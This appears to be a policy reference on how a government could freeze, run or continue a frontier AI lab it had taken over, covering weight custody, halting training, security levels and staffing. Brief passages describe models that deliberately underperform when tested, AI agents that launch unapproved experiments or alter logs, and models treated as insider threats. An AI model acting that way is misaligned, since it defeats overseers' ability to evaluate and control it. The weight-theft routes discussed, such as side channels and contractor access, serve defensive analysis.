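# Freezing a frontier AI lab or continuing its work: the possible goals of a government takeover

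## What a takeover of an AI lab is, and three goals it can have

In a government takeover of a frontier AI lab, a state gains the power to direct a company that builds the most capable AI models. The state may buy or seize the company, or it may leave its ownership unchanged and give its managers binding orders. Writers on AI policy have proposed or predicted takeovers for several reasons, chiefly developers losing control of a model, the misuse or theft of a model, and rivalry between the United States and China. As of December 2026, no government was publicly known to have taken over a frontier AI lab.

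A state that took over an AI lab would have to decide what the lab should do next. It could freeze the lab by locking up the models and stopping training, keep the existing products running, or go on building stronger models. Each goal requires different people, and many of the lab's employees may leave or refuse to cooperate when the state steps in. The continuity problem is the difficulty of keeping the necessary work going under those conditions. How difficult this is depends heavily on the goal, and at first sight a freeze looks much the easiest to staff.

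### How a frontier lab works

The frontier is the few models that top the benchmarks at a given time. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by the blogger jhallard, counted three or four private organisations able to produce such models in early 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. The essay draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab.

Each model these companies make is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. In the main training run, thousands of chips process a vast body of text, code and other data for weeks or months, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the data a little better. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, partly so that they can go back if the run goes wrong.

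In post-training, the next stage, staff show the model examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. This shapes the model's skills and behavior, and it is largely where the model's tendency to refuse certain requests comes from. An official who obtained the finished model could switch off the company's separate filters, but the tendency to refuse is encoded in the model's weights, and removing it takes more training.

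Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions, and it is what customers pay for. Like training, it uses computing power, much of which the labs rent. Anthropic's bill for computing and the infrastructure around it rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power and resell its Claude models. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. A state that seized Anthropic would therefore acquire contracts more than buildings. It would probably need the cloud companies' help to find every copy of the weights, and it would owe money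 for chips even if it left them idle.

Separate groups of employees handle the stages. Researchers choose a model's design and test ideas in small experiments. Data teams collect, clean and generate the material it learns from, and training engineers keep a run going across thousands of chips, any of which may fail. Post-training staff design the examples and rewards. Evaluation and safety teams then test the result for dangerous skills and bad behavior. Once a model is on sale, inference engineers keep it fast and available, and abuse teams watch for customers who want to use it for crime. Security staff guard the weights throughout. Sales, finance, legal and support staff deal with people and organizations outside the lab.

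Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Technical employees made up 56 per cent of the workforce, down from 61 per cent a year before, according to company figures in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. That makes roughly 3,000 technical employees.

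Far fewer people may be decisive. jhallard argues that the knowledge of a handful of researchers separates a frontier lab from one in the middle of the pack. These researchers specialise in fields such as model architecture, optimisation, reinforcement learning and numerical stability, and a specialist in one cannot easily replace a specialist in another. Much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down well enough for others to use. The essay's main evidence is Meta, which hired top researchers from rivals on pay packages of tens of millions of dollars but had still not caught up again with the leading US labs when jhallard wrote. Meta is only one company, and insiders have some reason to rate their colleagues' importance highly, but its experience suggests that money alone is not enough to assemble a working team.

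### From binding orders to seizure

A state takeover is usually called nationalisation, a word that covers both ownership and control, though a government can have one without the other. Cheng and Katzke separate the two in *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government is likely to gain power over AI labs. They use "total nationalisation" for turning a private company into a public asset under full state ownership and control. "Soft nationalisation" covers the many policy levers a government can use to increase its control over a company's direction, impact and applications without taking full ownership.

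They list thirteen sets of levers. The milder ones include reporting rules and government liaisons based permanently in the lab. Further along the scale, the state sits on a joint management committee, as it did with industry on the War Industries Board in the First World War, or appoints directors and executives, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. It can require its approval for large training runs, hold a switch that shuts down a running system, or allocate computing power centrally. Share purchases form a separate scale, from a minority stake to a full buyout.

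Cheng and Katzke expect the US government to use such levers one after another and to nationalise labs completely only as a last resort. They argue that a full takeover would damage the private competition that gave the United States its lead and would meet enormous legal and political resistance, while lesser powers would satisfy most security concerns. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Soft Nationalization* objected that this treats AI as a normal technology, and that many of the obstacles would stop mattering much if the government became very worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The objection is persuasive for the cases in this reference, since a government that takes over a lab in an emergency is already very worried.

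Anthropic's share structure separates much of the voting power from the right to profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before offering shares to the public, provides for a single Class F share that belongs to a company of its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, but no claim on profits. A trust of financially disinterested outsiders holds another special class of stock, also without economic rights, that generally lets it elect a majority of the board. A government could therefore buy every ordinary share on the market without gaining control of the founders' vote or the trust's.

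The public stakes under discussion in 2026 would have given the government even less control. President Trump said that the government might take equity in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, discussed reports of talks about a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI and argued that the state should hold any such stake passively, in a separate public fund with capped or suspended votes. The government would then own part of a lab without directing it. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, surveyed ideas including golden shares, which would give the state a veto when public safety is at risk. A veto suits a freeze far better than further development, because officials can use it to block a training run but not to have one carried out.

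In this reference, a takeover begins when officials can give binding orders about the lab's operations as a whole: what it trains, which models it runs, who may use them and who may access the weights. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) similarly treats nationalization as a question of custody, release authority, access and final decision rights, with formal seizure at the far end of a continuum. In its analysis, the United States moves in stages from visibility (reports and tests) to conditional permission to train or release, and then to operational integration. Only that last stage comes close to a takeover, with the government directing capacity and running classified development inside private firms.

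Reporting duties, pre-release tests and informal monitoring are not takeovers, because the company still makes the decisions. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a scenario in which a couple of officials visit each leading lab and ask, unofficially, to follow its progress. Such visits might help prepare for a takeover, and the government would learn from them which people it most needed to keep.

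Above the threshold, the form of a takeover will affect who stays. An order to the existing managers leaves contracts, pay and colleagues in place, at least at first. Replacing the executives unsettles the staff who trusted them. Outright seizure also puts the employees' shares in question. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's outstanding stock options alone had a paper value of $98.2 billion in mid-2026, and that employees could already exercise about half of that.

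By this test, no government had taken over a frontier lab as of the start of December 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first called for oversight. The labs had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, and Amodei was still suggesting that the government should have authority to block training or releases. The Cairo Review judged in June that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization", though soft nationalisation was under way. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the June 2026 suspension of one of the company's models both concerned particular uses or products, and Anthropic kept running itself.

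Some writers still called for full public ownership. Schneier, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposed converting the two companies into national labs under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for nationalization whether or not they fail, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction.

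China is harder to classify because its government already shapes the conduct of AI companies through party channels, model registration, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review calls this state steering. The Chinese government could turn this influence into direct command faster than the US government could with any of its own powers. But the influence also gives it less need to seize a lab, and a blunt takeover could drive away the engineers the lab needs to perform well.

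### The three goals and their neighbours

In a custodial freeze, the state secures a lab's models and halts further training, without trying to improve them. Securing the models means knowing where the weights are, controlling who can access them and keeping at least one intact copy. In a full freeze, nobody runs the models either. In a freeze with service, some or all users can still use the models, but nobody alters them.

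When the goal is to keep products running, the state tries to give existing customers substantially the same service as before the takeover. It allows whatever maintenance that takes, including small amounts of training, but does not seek stronger models. A freeze with service is the strict version of this goal, in which the state must keep the service running without changing the models' weights.

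Continued frontier development means training new models meant to match or beat the best in the world. That standard keeps rising, and jhallard describes the top leaderboard positions as changing hands within weeks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes the national-scale version as a US National Project, in which the government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt, rate the project's risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high.

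A freeze differs from deletion and from a voluntary pause. Deletion destroys the weights, so a restart would require training a model again or finding a copy that the deleters had missed. A freeze preserves the weights, which allows work to resume but leaves them at risk of theft. A voluntary pause leaves the company in charge. Ya Libnan reported that Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks in 2026. The company kept its staff and managers and could end the delay when it chose.

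A release ban keeps a model from the public while the lab goes on training and using it. That internal use can be large. Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of the company's own use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, first exceeded its monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock-based pay, in April 2026. All of that use could continue under a release ban, including the use of one model to build the next.

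Barnett and Scher use "the Halt" to mean a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems, which would last until the field had justified confidence that work could resume without catastrophic risk. It would require an "Off Switch", their term for the technical, legal and institutional machinery for monitoring and stopping dangerous work everywhere. Freezing one lab doesn't require this machinery, but it leaves every rival free to train models.

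Two cases test what a freeze allows. Suppose the state is running a freeze with service and finds a dangerous flaw, such as a phrasing that makes the model give instructions for a weapon. Engineers could repair it with a short training run, known as a fine-tune. The purpose is safety, but the fine-tune changes the weights, produces a new model that somebody has to test, and requires post-training specialists, who are among the people most likely to have left. jhallard points out that even the labs do not fully understand how a model's intelligence relates to its alignment, meaning how well its conduct fits what its makers intend. Nobody can therefore promise that a repair will affect only the flaw.

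The repair therefore falls outside a custodial freeze. A state that insists on it has moved to the goal of keeping products running, if only for one model. To stay within the freeze, it can add a filter around the model, go back to an earlier checkpoint, withdraw the affected feature or turn the service off. Excluding the repair weakens the argument for freezing, because it makes post-training experts unnecessary partly by definition, and a government with millions of users on a flawed model may find that definition hard to keep to.

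A custodial freeze allows safety research that leaves the weights unchanged, such as questioning a model, measuring its abilities or examining its internal activity while it runs. A full freeze rules out this work because researchers could study the stored numbers but not run them. Some safety experiments retrain a copy of the model to see whether hidden behaviour comes out. These fall outside the freeze because they create a new checkpoint, which may be more dangerous than the original. Each researcher with access also adds a route by which the weights could leak. The research may well be worth that risk, but a freeze can succeed without it, so the freeze's minimum staff does not include these researchers.

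The table breaks the goals into tasks. The division is this reference's own and assumes a lab that rents most of its computing power.

| Task | Full freeze | Freeze with service | Keeping products running | Continued frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and guard every copy of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control staff access, passwords and keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
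| Preserve checkpoints, code and records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop training and block new runs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maintain data-centre contracts | Storage only | Yes | Yes | Yes, with growth |
| Run inference and fix outages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watch for misuse and malfunction | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bill, support and inform customers | Closure notices only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
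| Repair flaws through further training | No | No | When necessary | Yes |
| Test new or altered models | No | No | When necessary | Yes |
| Gather and generate training data | No | No | A little | Yes |
| Design models and run small experiments | No | No | No | Yes |
| Carry out large training runs | No | No | No | Yes |
| Post-train new models | No | No | No | Yes |

Continued development includes serving customers because, in jhallard's account, their use of a model provides training data and revenue for its successor. A freeze that keeps the models available to customers has most of the same requirements as keeping products running, and the list of requirements becomes really short only when the models are off.

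### The case for a freeze as the easier goal

The central claim is that a custodial freeze needs far less lab-specific expertise than the other goals and is still worth having. It rests on five premises:

1. A freeze involves fewer tasks.
2. Those tasks have better documentation.
3. Outsiders can do them.
4. They depend less on willing staff.
5. The result stays useful for as long as the state needs it.

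The table supports the claim about the number of tasks for a full freeze, but supports it less well when the models keep serving users. The number of tasks is also a poor guide to difficulty, since one hard task can be more difficult than several easy ones combined. Finding every copy of the weights may be such a task at a lab whose models run in several companies' data centres.

Outside help is easier to find for work that is well documented. Access control, storage, backups and stopping computing jobs are routine at any large computing business, and cloud companies, contractors and government security agencies all employ people who do this work. Frontier research has no comparable documentation. jhallard describes experiments that succeed for reasons nobody can explain and decisions that staff make under time pressure on little more than instinct. But a freeze also requires some knowledge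 of the particular lab. An outside engineer can lock a storage system but would need the lab's staff to identify which of its thousands of folders hold a usable checkpoint.

Continuing a lab's work takes more willingness from its staff than freezing it does, and a different kind. Building new frontier models requires long hours and initiative, and the state can replace a chief executive but "can't force a researcher to show up and sprint 80 hours a week", as jhallard puts it. In the essay's thought experiment, a lab under compulsion takes twice the normal time to deliver a fine-tune, and three or four important people leave within a month. The scenario is invented, so those figures only illustrate how compulsion could slow a lab. A freeze requires little enthusiasm, but in its first hours it requires honesty, because one hostile employee with the right access could copy the weights or withhold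 the key to an encrypted store. Low morale would ruin a research programme, but it would harm a freeze far less than a single act of sabotage.

Good staffing does not settle whether the result stays useful. For a government that wants a model's abilities, a frozen model is what jhallard calls "a depreciating asset," since rivals' closed models overtake it within a quarter and within a year it may trail what capable hobbyists run on their own machines. If the government froze the lab to stop a dangerous training run, the freeze remains useful until another developer reaches the same danger, however old the models become. The premise can thus hold for one takeover goal and fail for another.

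### Measuring the gap

To compare the goals task by task, this reference uses a simple measure of its own. For each task,

**gap = N − R − S**

where N is the number of people needed with lab-specific knowledge, R is the number of those people who stay, and S is the number of substitutes available before the outage becomes intolerable. A goal fails if any essential task has a positive gap. If a task needs six such people, four stay and one substitute can learn the work in time, the gap is one, and a surplus of staff elsewhere in the building does not close it.

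The rule works task by task because frontier skills do not transfer easily, and an average across the lab would hide the one team whose departure would stop all work. N counts only people who need to know this particular lab, so it excludes data centre guards and accountants. Good records lower N. Kalash suggests governments that put money or computing power into AI companies should ask for two things in return: continuity obligations, and escrow, which means depositing safety documentation or essential model infrastructure with a third party. Either would shrink the gap before a takeover.

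R counts people who are willing to work and whom the state allows to work. Someone who stays but does half the work counts as half a person. jhallard notes that a meaningful share of staff at frontier labs are on visas, and a government that required security clearances might exclude specialists who were willing to stay.

The deadline behind S varies widely. A live service may have hours before its customers suffer, whereas weights can be left in secure storage for weeks while a new custodian learns the system. A frontier research programme might tolerate a few weeks' delay, but few outsiders could acquire a lab's tacit knowledge in that time. The obvious human substitutes are former employees, staff from rival labs and engineers at the cloud companies.

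AI systems are the least predictable substitute. According to the company filing that Rai describes, Claude made more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and it also runs experiments, produces training data and automates evaluations. Financial Express reported that by August, AI agents in the company's research organisations were working 19 hours for every human hour. These are the company's own figures, from a time when it was seeking investors, and hours of work do not measure judgement. Employees still directed the agents. jhallard leaves open whether the core researchers are replaceable at all, suggesting that the last fifty people in the building may keep their leverage indefinitely or that their number may keep shrinking.

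If it shrinks, the gap for continued development narrows, and so does the advantage of a freeze. A full freeze gains nothing from this kind of help because it switches off the lab's own models. And a state that took over the lab because it distrusted those models could hardly use them to replace staff.

The measure also leaves out how well specialists work together. Meta's experience suggests that a lab can have enough experts and still fall behind, so a gap of zero or less on every task does not guarantee success, especially at the frontier. A positive gap on an essential task is a more reliable signal, because it means nobody will be available to do some of the necessary work.

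## What it takes to freeze a lab

A custodial freeze takes six steps: listing the copies of the weights, taking over accounts and keys, closing the routes by which data could leave, stopping training, deciding which models may still run, and preserving logs. No government has done this to a frontier lab, so the times in the table are rough estimates. They assume that the managers cooperate and that the lab rents most of its computing power.

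| Step | Who can do most of the work | What only the lab's staff know | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every copy of the weights | Storage engineers, cloud companies | Which files are usable models, and who made private copies | Days for the main copies, weeks for the rest |
| Take over accounts and keys | Security contractors, government cyber agencies | Which accounts matter and who holds the keys | Hours to days |
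| Limit what can leave | Network engineers, cloud companies | Which transfers the lab's systems depend on | Hours for a blunt block, months for a selective one |
| Stop training and save its state | Cloud companies, the lab's engineers on duty | Which jobs are training and what a restart needs | Minutes to hours |
| Decide which models may run | Officials and outside testers | What each model can do and what depends on it | Hours to switch off, weeks to judge |
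| Preserve logs and evidence | Government investigators, cloud companies | Where the logs are and what the entries mean | Hours to stop deletion, days to copy |

The steps have to overlap. If officials waited for a complete list of copies before blocking ways to take them out of the lab, a hostile employee would have weeks to take one. A sensible custodian would restrict access and stop the deletion of logs in the first few hours, then compile the list with those controls in place.

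### Finding and holding the copies

A frontier model exists in many places. A report on protecting weights from theft by RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, considered five settings where a lab must guard them: training, research on finished models, internal use, service to the public, and sites where a separate organisation runs the model. Each setting has its own copies. A training run saves a series of checkpoints, researchers make altered versions for experiments, and a popular product needs many identical copies running in parallel. Some of the copies that serve Anthropic's users are probably in data centres owned by the cloud companies that resell its models.

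Other copies may be on researchers' laptops. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights there, though she expected labs to cut back on this. An outside engineer can search the main storage systems for very large files, and a cloud company can list the storage that the lab rents. But only the people who made the files can easily tell the best model from an abandoned experiment, or say whether somebody took a copy home.

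The search for copies of the model weights will go much faster if the lab has already gathered them into a few controlled and monitored systems, which RAND treated as a prerequisite for many other protections. Such a lab can hand over most of the list of copies on the first day, while a lab that hasn't done this would have to draw up the list as its staff were leaving. Missing even one copy can defeat the purpose of the search because, as RAND pointed out, a thief who finds a less protected copy does not have to break the defences around the others.

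Whoever controls the accounts decides who can read, copy or delete the weights. The custodian needs the administrator accounts at the lab and at each cloud company, the keys that decrypt stored weights, and the credentials that programs use to connect to one another. The custodian also needs to control contractors' accounts. According to the newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Using a model gives someone much less than holding its weights does, but a custodian who changed only the employees' passwords would leave routes like this open.

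Cooperative managers could transfer most accounts within hours. If the people with the keys refuse, good security makes the custodian's position worse. RAND's highest level of protection includes keys that nobody can recover by another route. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that two authorised people approve every critical operation on the most sensitive models. A rule that stops a lone thief in this way would also stop a custodian if the authorised people had resigned. The state therefore has good reason to replace the keys while their holders are still employed, even if it has to pay them generously to stay for a week.

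To keep the weights from being copied out, network engineers can block large outgoing transfers, disable removable drives and cut connections to outside systems. The size of the weights helps, because large files take longer to move. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, at about one terabyte. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to transfer, which gives guards time to notice. Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed sharply about limits of this kind. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. In a full freeze, the harm to legitimate use hardly matters, because nobody is using the models. In a freeze with service, engineers have to work out which traffic the product needs, because blocking too much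 could take it down.

The custodian also has to restrict the labs' AI agents, which often have access to internal systems. Thiergart argued that security teams should treat the models as a new type of insider threat. If the state stepped in because a model had misbehaved, it should withdraw the agents' permissions before dealing with human accounts. The 2026 draft standard does not yet include measures specific to misaligned models, but Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the defences against foreign states to work against them too.

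### Stopping the training runs

Stopping a training run is the easiest step technically. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) calls the process for pausing a single run uncomplicated and expects the delay to come from getting permission. She describes a project already under US government control and proposes that one designated employee carry out every order to pause. Junior technical staff could trigger a short halt, but might have to justify it within the hour and get more senior approval to extend it. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same employee. The data centres in her plan are air-gapped (cut off from outside networks), so nobody could stop a run remotely.

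A government that took over a private lab would have no such employee unless it had asked the lab to name one beforehand. Otherwise, it would have to find the engineers on duty or tell the cloud company to cut off the chips. The labs have the skill, since Anthropic held back a main training run for six weeks in 2026 on its own initiative.

Most training runs survive an abrupt stop because the lab can go back to the latest checkpoint. To continue the same run later, engineers need the weights, the settings, the training program's record of its recent adjustments, and its place in the data. An outsider can preserve these by copying everything the job has written and leaving the sorting for later. If officials fear the model itself, they may prefer to lose the work done since the previous checkpoint rather than save another copy of the model.

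The custodian is more likely to have trouble with runs restarting than with stopping them. Large computing systems often relaunch failed jobs automatically, and AI agents may start new experiments without approval. The custodian therefore has to revoke the chip allocations as well as end the jobs.

Short fine-tunes are harder to catch than main training runs because they can use far fewer chips. Some also resemble ordinary service. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better answers, much of the work is running the model to produce answers, just as it does for customers. A full freeze avoids this problem by turning off every chip that holds the weights. If service continues during the freeze, somebody has to know the lab's systems well enough to tell a customer's request from a training job.

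### Deciding which models may run

Officials can have a model switched off within hours, but they need technical advice to decide which models to leave on. Barnett offers a possible test, which classes a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could directly cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to build another system that would, or be modified to do either. The international plan he analyses assumes that no existing model meets this test, so it leaves them running. A custodian could apply the same test to one lab's models, locking up those that meet it and keeping the rest available.

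The lab's evaluation staff and outside testers would have to apply the test, and they could not be sure of the result. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. A cautious custodian would leave every unreleased model off until testers had examined it, which would cause little disruption because no customer depends on it. Switching off popular products is a much harder choice because it harms users immediately.

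The custodian must also decide how the lab may use its existing models internally. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone, without new training. If the custodian stopped training but let researchers keep using such a model, they might still learn a great deal about how to build its successor. A custodian who wants to stop progress must therefore restrict research use as well as training. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests approving internal use for some purposes and not others, which would allow safety tests without allowing work on a stronger model.

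A custodian has to control the stored copies of a model separately from the product, because switching off a service does not secure the model behind it. When one of Anthropic's models was suspended in June 2026, for instance, the company remained in charge of its own operations.

### Preserving the record

Logs record who opened a checkpoint, where a file went and what an agent did. Investigators can use them to reconstruct an accident or a theft, and the custodian can use them to complete the list of copies. Many computer systems delete old logs on a schedule, so the order to keep them should go to the lab and its cloud providers in the first hours. Government investigators already know how to copy digital evidence and record who has handled it, but they would need the lab's engineers to explain the entries, since a transfer of several terabytes could be a theft or a routine product launch.

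The logs may not be reliable evidence, because an employee or an AI agent with enough access could have altered them. RAND recommends protecting logs in hardware at its fourth security level. A custodian who finds ordinary software logs should compare them with the cloud company's records of storage and network traffic. Copies made before the logging began, or on a machine it didn't cover, may not appear in either set of records.

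### Why use is harder to stop than training

According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on only a few. A training run that large occupies large data centres, uses a lot of power and needs engineers to keep it going. It also depends on suppliers and landlords whom officials can identify, and the state can end it by cutting off the chips.

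Running a finished model requires none of this. One person with a copy and a few suitable chips can do it in an ordinary building, which a government would have to find to stop them. Stopping the use of a dangerous model everywhere would mean monitoring even small groups of chips, which Barnett considers substantially harder than restricting training. He therefore argues that governments should prevent such models from being trained.

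Barnett was writing about worldwide restraint, but freezing a single lab is a narrower task. If every copy of a model is in a known data centre, the state can stop its use almost as easily as it can stop training, by switching off the machines. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, likewise call it relatively straightforward to shut down a dangerous system confined to data centres, but they doubt whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. Stray copies are therefore a custodian's main difficulty, and listing every copy matters more than stopping jobs, though it takes longer.

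Barnett says that the contrast between training and use reflects the current way of building AI and that future developments may blur it. Letting a model reason for longer already improves its answers without further training. A freeze on training therefore does not stop an existing model from achieving more, especially if the people running it can give it more computing power.

### Why nobody can prove a deletion

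If copies are so troublesome, a government might prefer to delete the model and be done with it. Barnett thinks that once others know that a model exists, it may be infeasible to prove to them that every copy is gone, even if it is. His reasons are these:

- Weights are software, and copying them is easy.
- Ordinary training already produces many copies, because the lab runs many instances of the model on separate chips and saves numerous checkpoints.
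- Even a log that nobody can alter would not settle the matter. An attacker might extract weights from a chip by measuring physical traces of its activity, a method known as a side-channel attack.
- The developer could do this far more easily than an outsider, and may have a motive to keep a hidden copy.
- A copy may have left before anyone began watching.

Barnett concludes that verifiably deleting weights is an unsolved problem. Once a developer has created a catastrophically dangerous model, he recommends at least monitoring what the developer runs and continuing to watch for leaks. His argument supports his institute's case for a halt, but the points about copies, checkpoints and earlier theft hold even if one rejects that case.

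He is concerned with proof that would satisfy a rival state, a very demanding standard. A custodian that only wants to be reasonably confident itself can compare storage records, search backups and question staff. Those checks would probably find nearly all the copies at a cooperative and well-organised lab, but they could not rule out a hidden copy, which would be enough to run the model.

A freeze leaves the same uncertainty as deletion about whether other copies exist, but less depends on the answer because the custodian doesn't have to claim that there are none. The custodian does keep a known copy, though, and has to guard it for as long as the freeze lasts.

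### How ready the tools are

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis examined the tools governments would need to restrict training, inference and post-training, and graded each by technological readiness. A tool graded "high" faces no technological hurdles, and one graded "medium" would take significant effort to put into practice. A tool graded "low" has no working prototype, or nobody has yet defined important parts of it.

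The measures with a high grade include inspecting data centres, monitoring them continuously, and imposing controls on them, such as switches that shut down the chips. These would be enough to stop a large training run. Structured access, which lets a limited set of users reach a model under controlled conditions, also has a high grade and would suit a freeze that left some models in service. Securing model weights, securing research secrets, and concentrating chips in a few registered data centres each have a medium grade.

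Several measures that would make a leaked copy of a model less dangerous have a low grade. These include making models that run only on particular hardware, so that a thief couldn't easily use them elsewhere, and models that nobody can fine-tune to bring out new dangerous abilities, which would help to restrict post-training after a theft. Monitoring through special features built into chips or through software also has a low grade, and Barnett and colleagues think people may subvert software monitoring more easily than other controls.

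They call their assessments preliminary and made them in 2025 for national or global halts. Freezing one lab requires fewer of the tools. The grades cover only the technology, so a government may still lack the trained staff or legal authority to carry out a measure with a high grade. The grades still fit the stages of a freeze. Tools exist today for entering a known building and turning off its machines, but few exist for controlling a copy of a model that has left the building.

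### Protection against a hostile state

How well a custodian can guard the remaining copies of the weights depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. It drew on interviews with security and AI experts and listed 38 ways someone might steal weights. The levels are now commonly used to assess security at frontier labs.

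| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop | Examples of RAND's measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, basic access records |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and hostile insiders | Tighter access to weights, two independent layers of defence |
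| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data enforced by hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, eight layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, the level needed to withstand a determined state attack, was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some of the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and others well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3 in 2026. The labs do not publish their own assessments, and neither estimate rests on a public audit. Both estimates place the labs about two levels short of SL5.

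According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5 and is likely to remain so until AI can automate much of AI research. The SL5 Task Force, an industry effort that Thiergart co-leads, has drafted a standard that aims to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of the public's. It concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff vetting because a lab cannot add them at short notice. Once this groundwork is in place, a lab should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A custodian who takes over before the switch cannot count on having SL5 defences.

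Much of this difficulty comes from protecting weights while people are using them. RAND did not think standard methods and off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL5 design keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are used to serve customers, and RAND calls for more research on how to serve customers at that level. Thiergart asked in her talk whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. Her task force also found that current AI chips fall short of what SL5 needs and that new security features take years to develop.

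A full freeze avoids many of these problems. Nobody has to run the weights, so the custodian can encrypt a few copies and store them offline in a facility the government already uses for secret material. Preparing such storage might take weeks. The long programme of specialist security engineering is mainly for a freeze with service, in which the models must stay on working chips and answer outside users.

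Model weights can be stolen from the government too. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. And if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights before the takeover, the freeze has no effect on the stolen copy.

### Whose expertise the freeze needs

A state has things that a lab can't easily buy, including guarded buildings, investigators and the power to give orders to cloud companies. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI labs face threats from other states that no single company can address alone. It calls on governments to share classified intelligence about attacks, pay for protection that companies can't justify commercially, and help vet staff with access to sensitive AI systems. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies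 that sell AI security services and would profit if governments took this advice. RAND and the SL5 Task Force also see a possible need for government help at the highest security level. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the paper's authors also co-wrote the RAND report and others contributed to the task force's draft.

Only the lab's staff know how their lab works, and no intelligence agency or cloud company can supply that knowledge quickly. Staff can point to the folder with the best checkpoint, name the researcher who made a private copy, explain an odd log entry and say which automated job will restart at midnight.

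A frozen lab has much less work to do than an operating one, so a custodian might manage with a few dozen essential insiders (N in the earlier measure), including the engineers who know the storage, the accounts and the training system. This is a guess, but it is far below the roughly 3,000 technical employees at Anthropic. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought that a lab could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people with access to the low tens, though others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. That figure is a condition for security, not an estimate of how many people a lab needs in order to work.

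The state could easily shut out the people it needs by mistake. Thiergart described US security clearance as too slow for the AI industry and said that an extremely high proportion of the labs' technical staff were not US citizens. If officials suspended every employee without a clearance on the first day, they might lose whoever knew where the checkpoints were. They can reduce this risk by having an engineer sit beside a cleared official and identify the files on the official's screen, without giving the engineer any passwords. A few days of such interviews might be enough for a freeze, but continued development would need the same engineer at work for months.

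Freezing a lab takes more skill than its reputation suggests. Stopping the machines is simple, and ordinary specialists can handle most of the storage and access control. But finding the copies takes honest, knowledgeable insiders, and keeping a model in service while a hostile state attacks it takes some of the hardest engineering in computer security. Unlike the alternatives, a full freeze needs the insiders only briefly. If they resign after a month of careful handover, the custodian can probably manage without them.

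### Know-how in employees' heads

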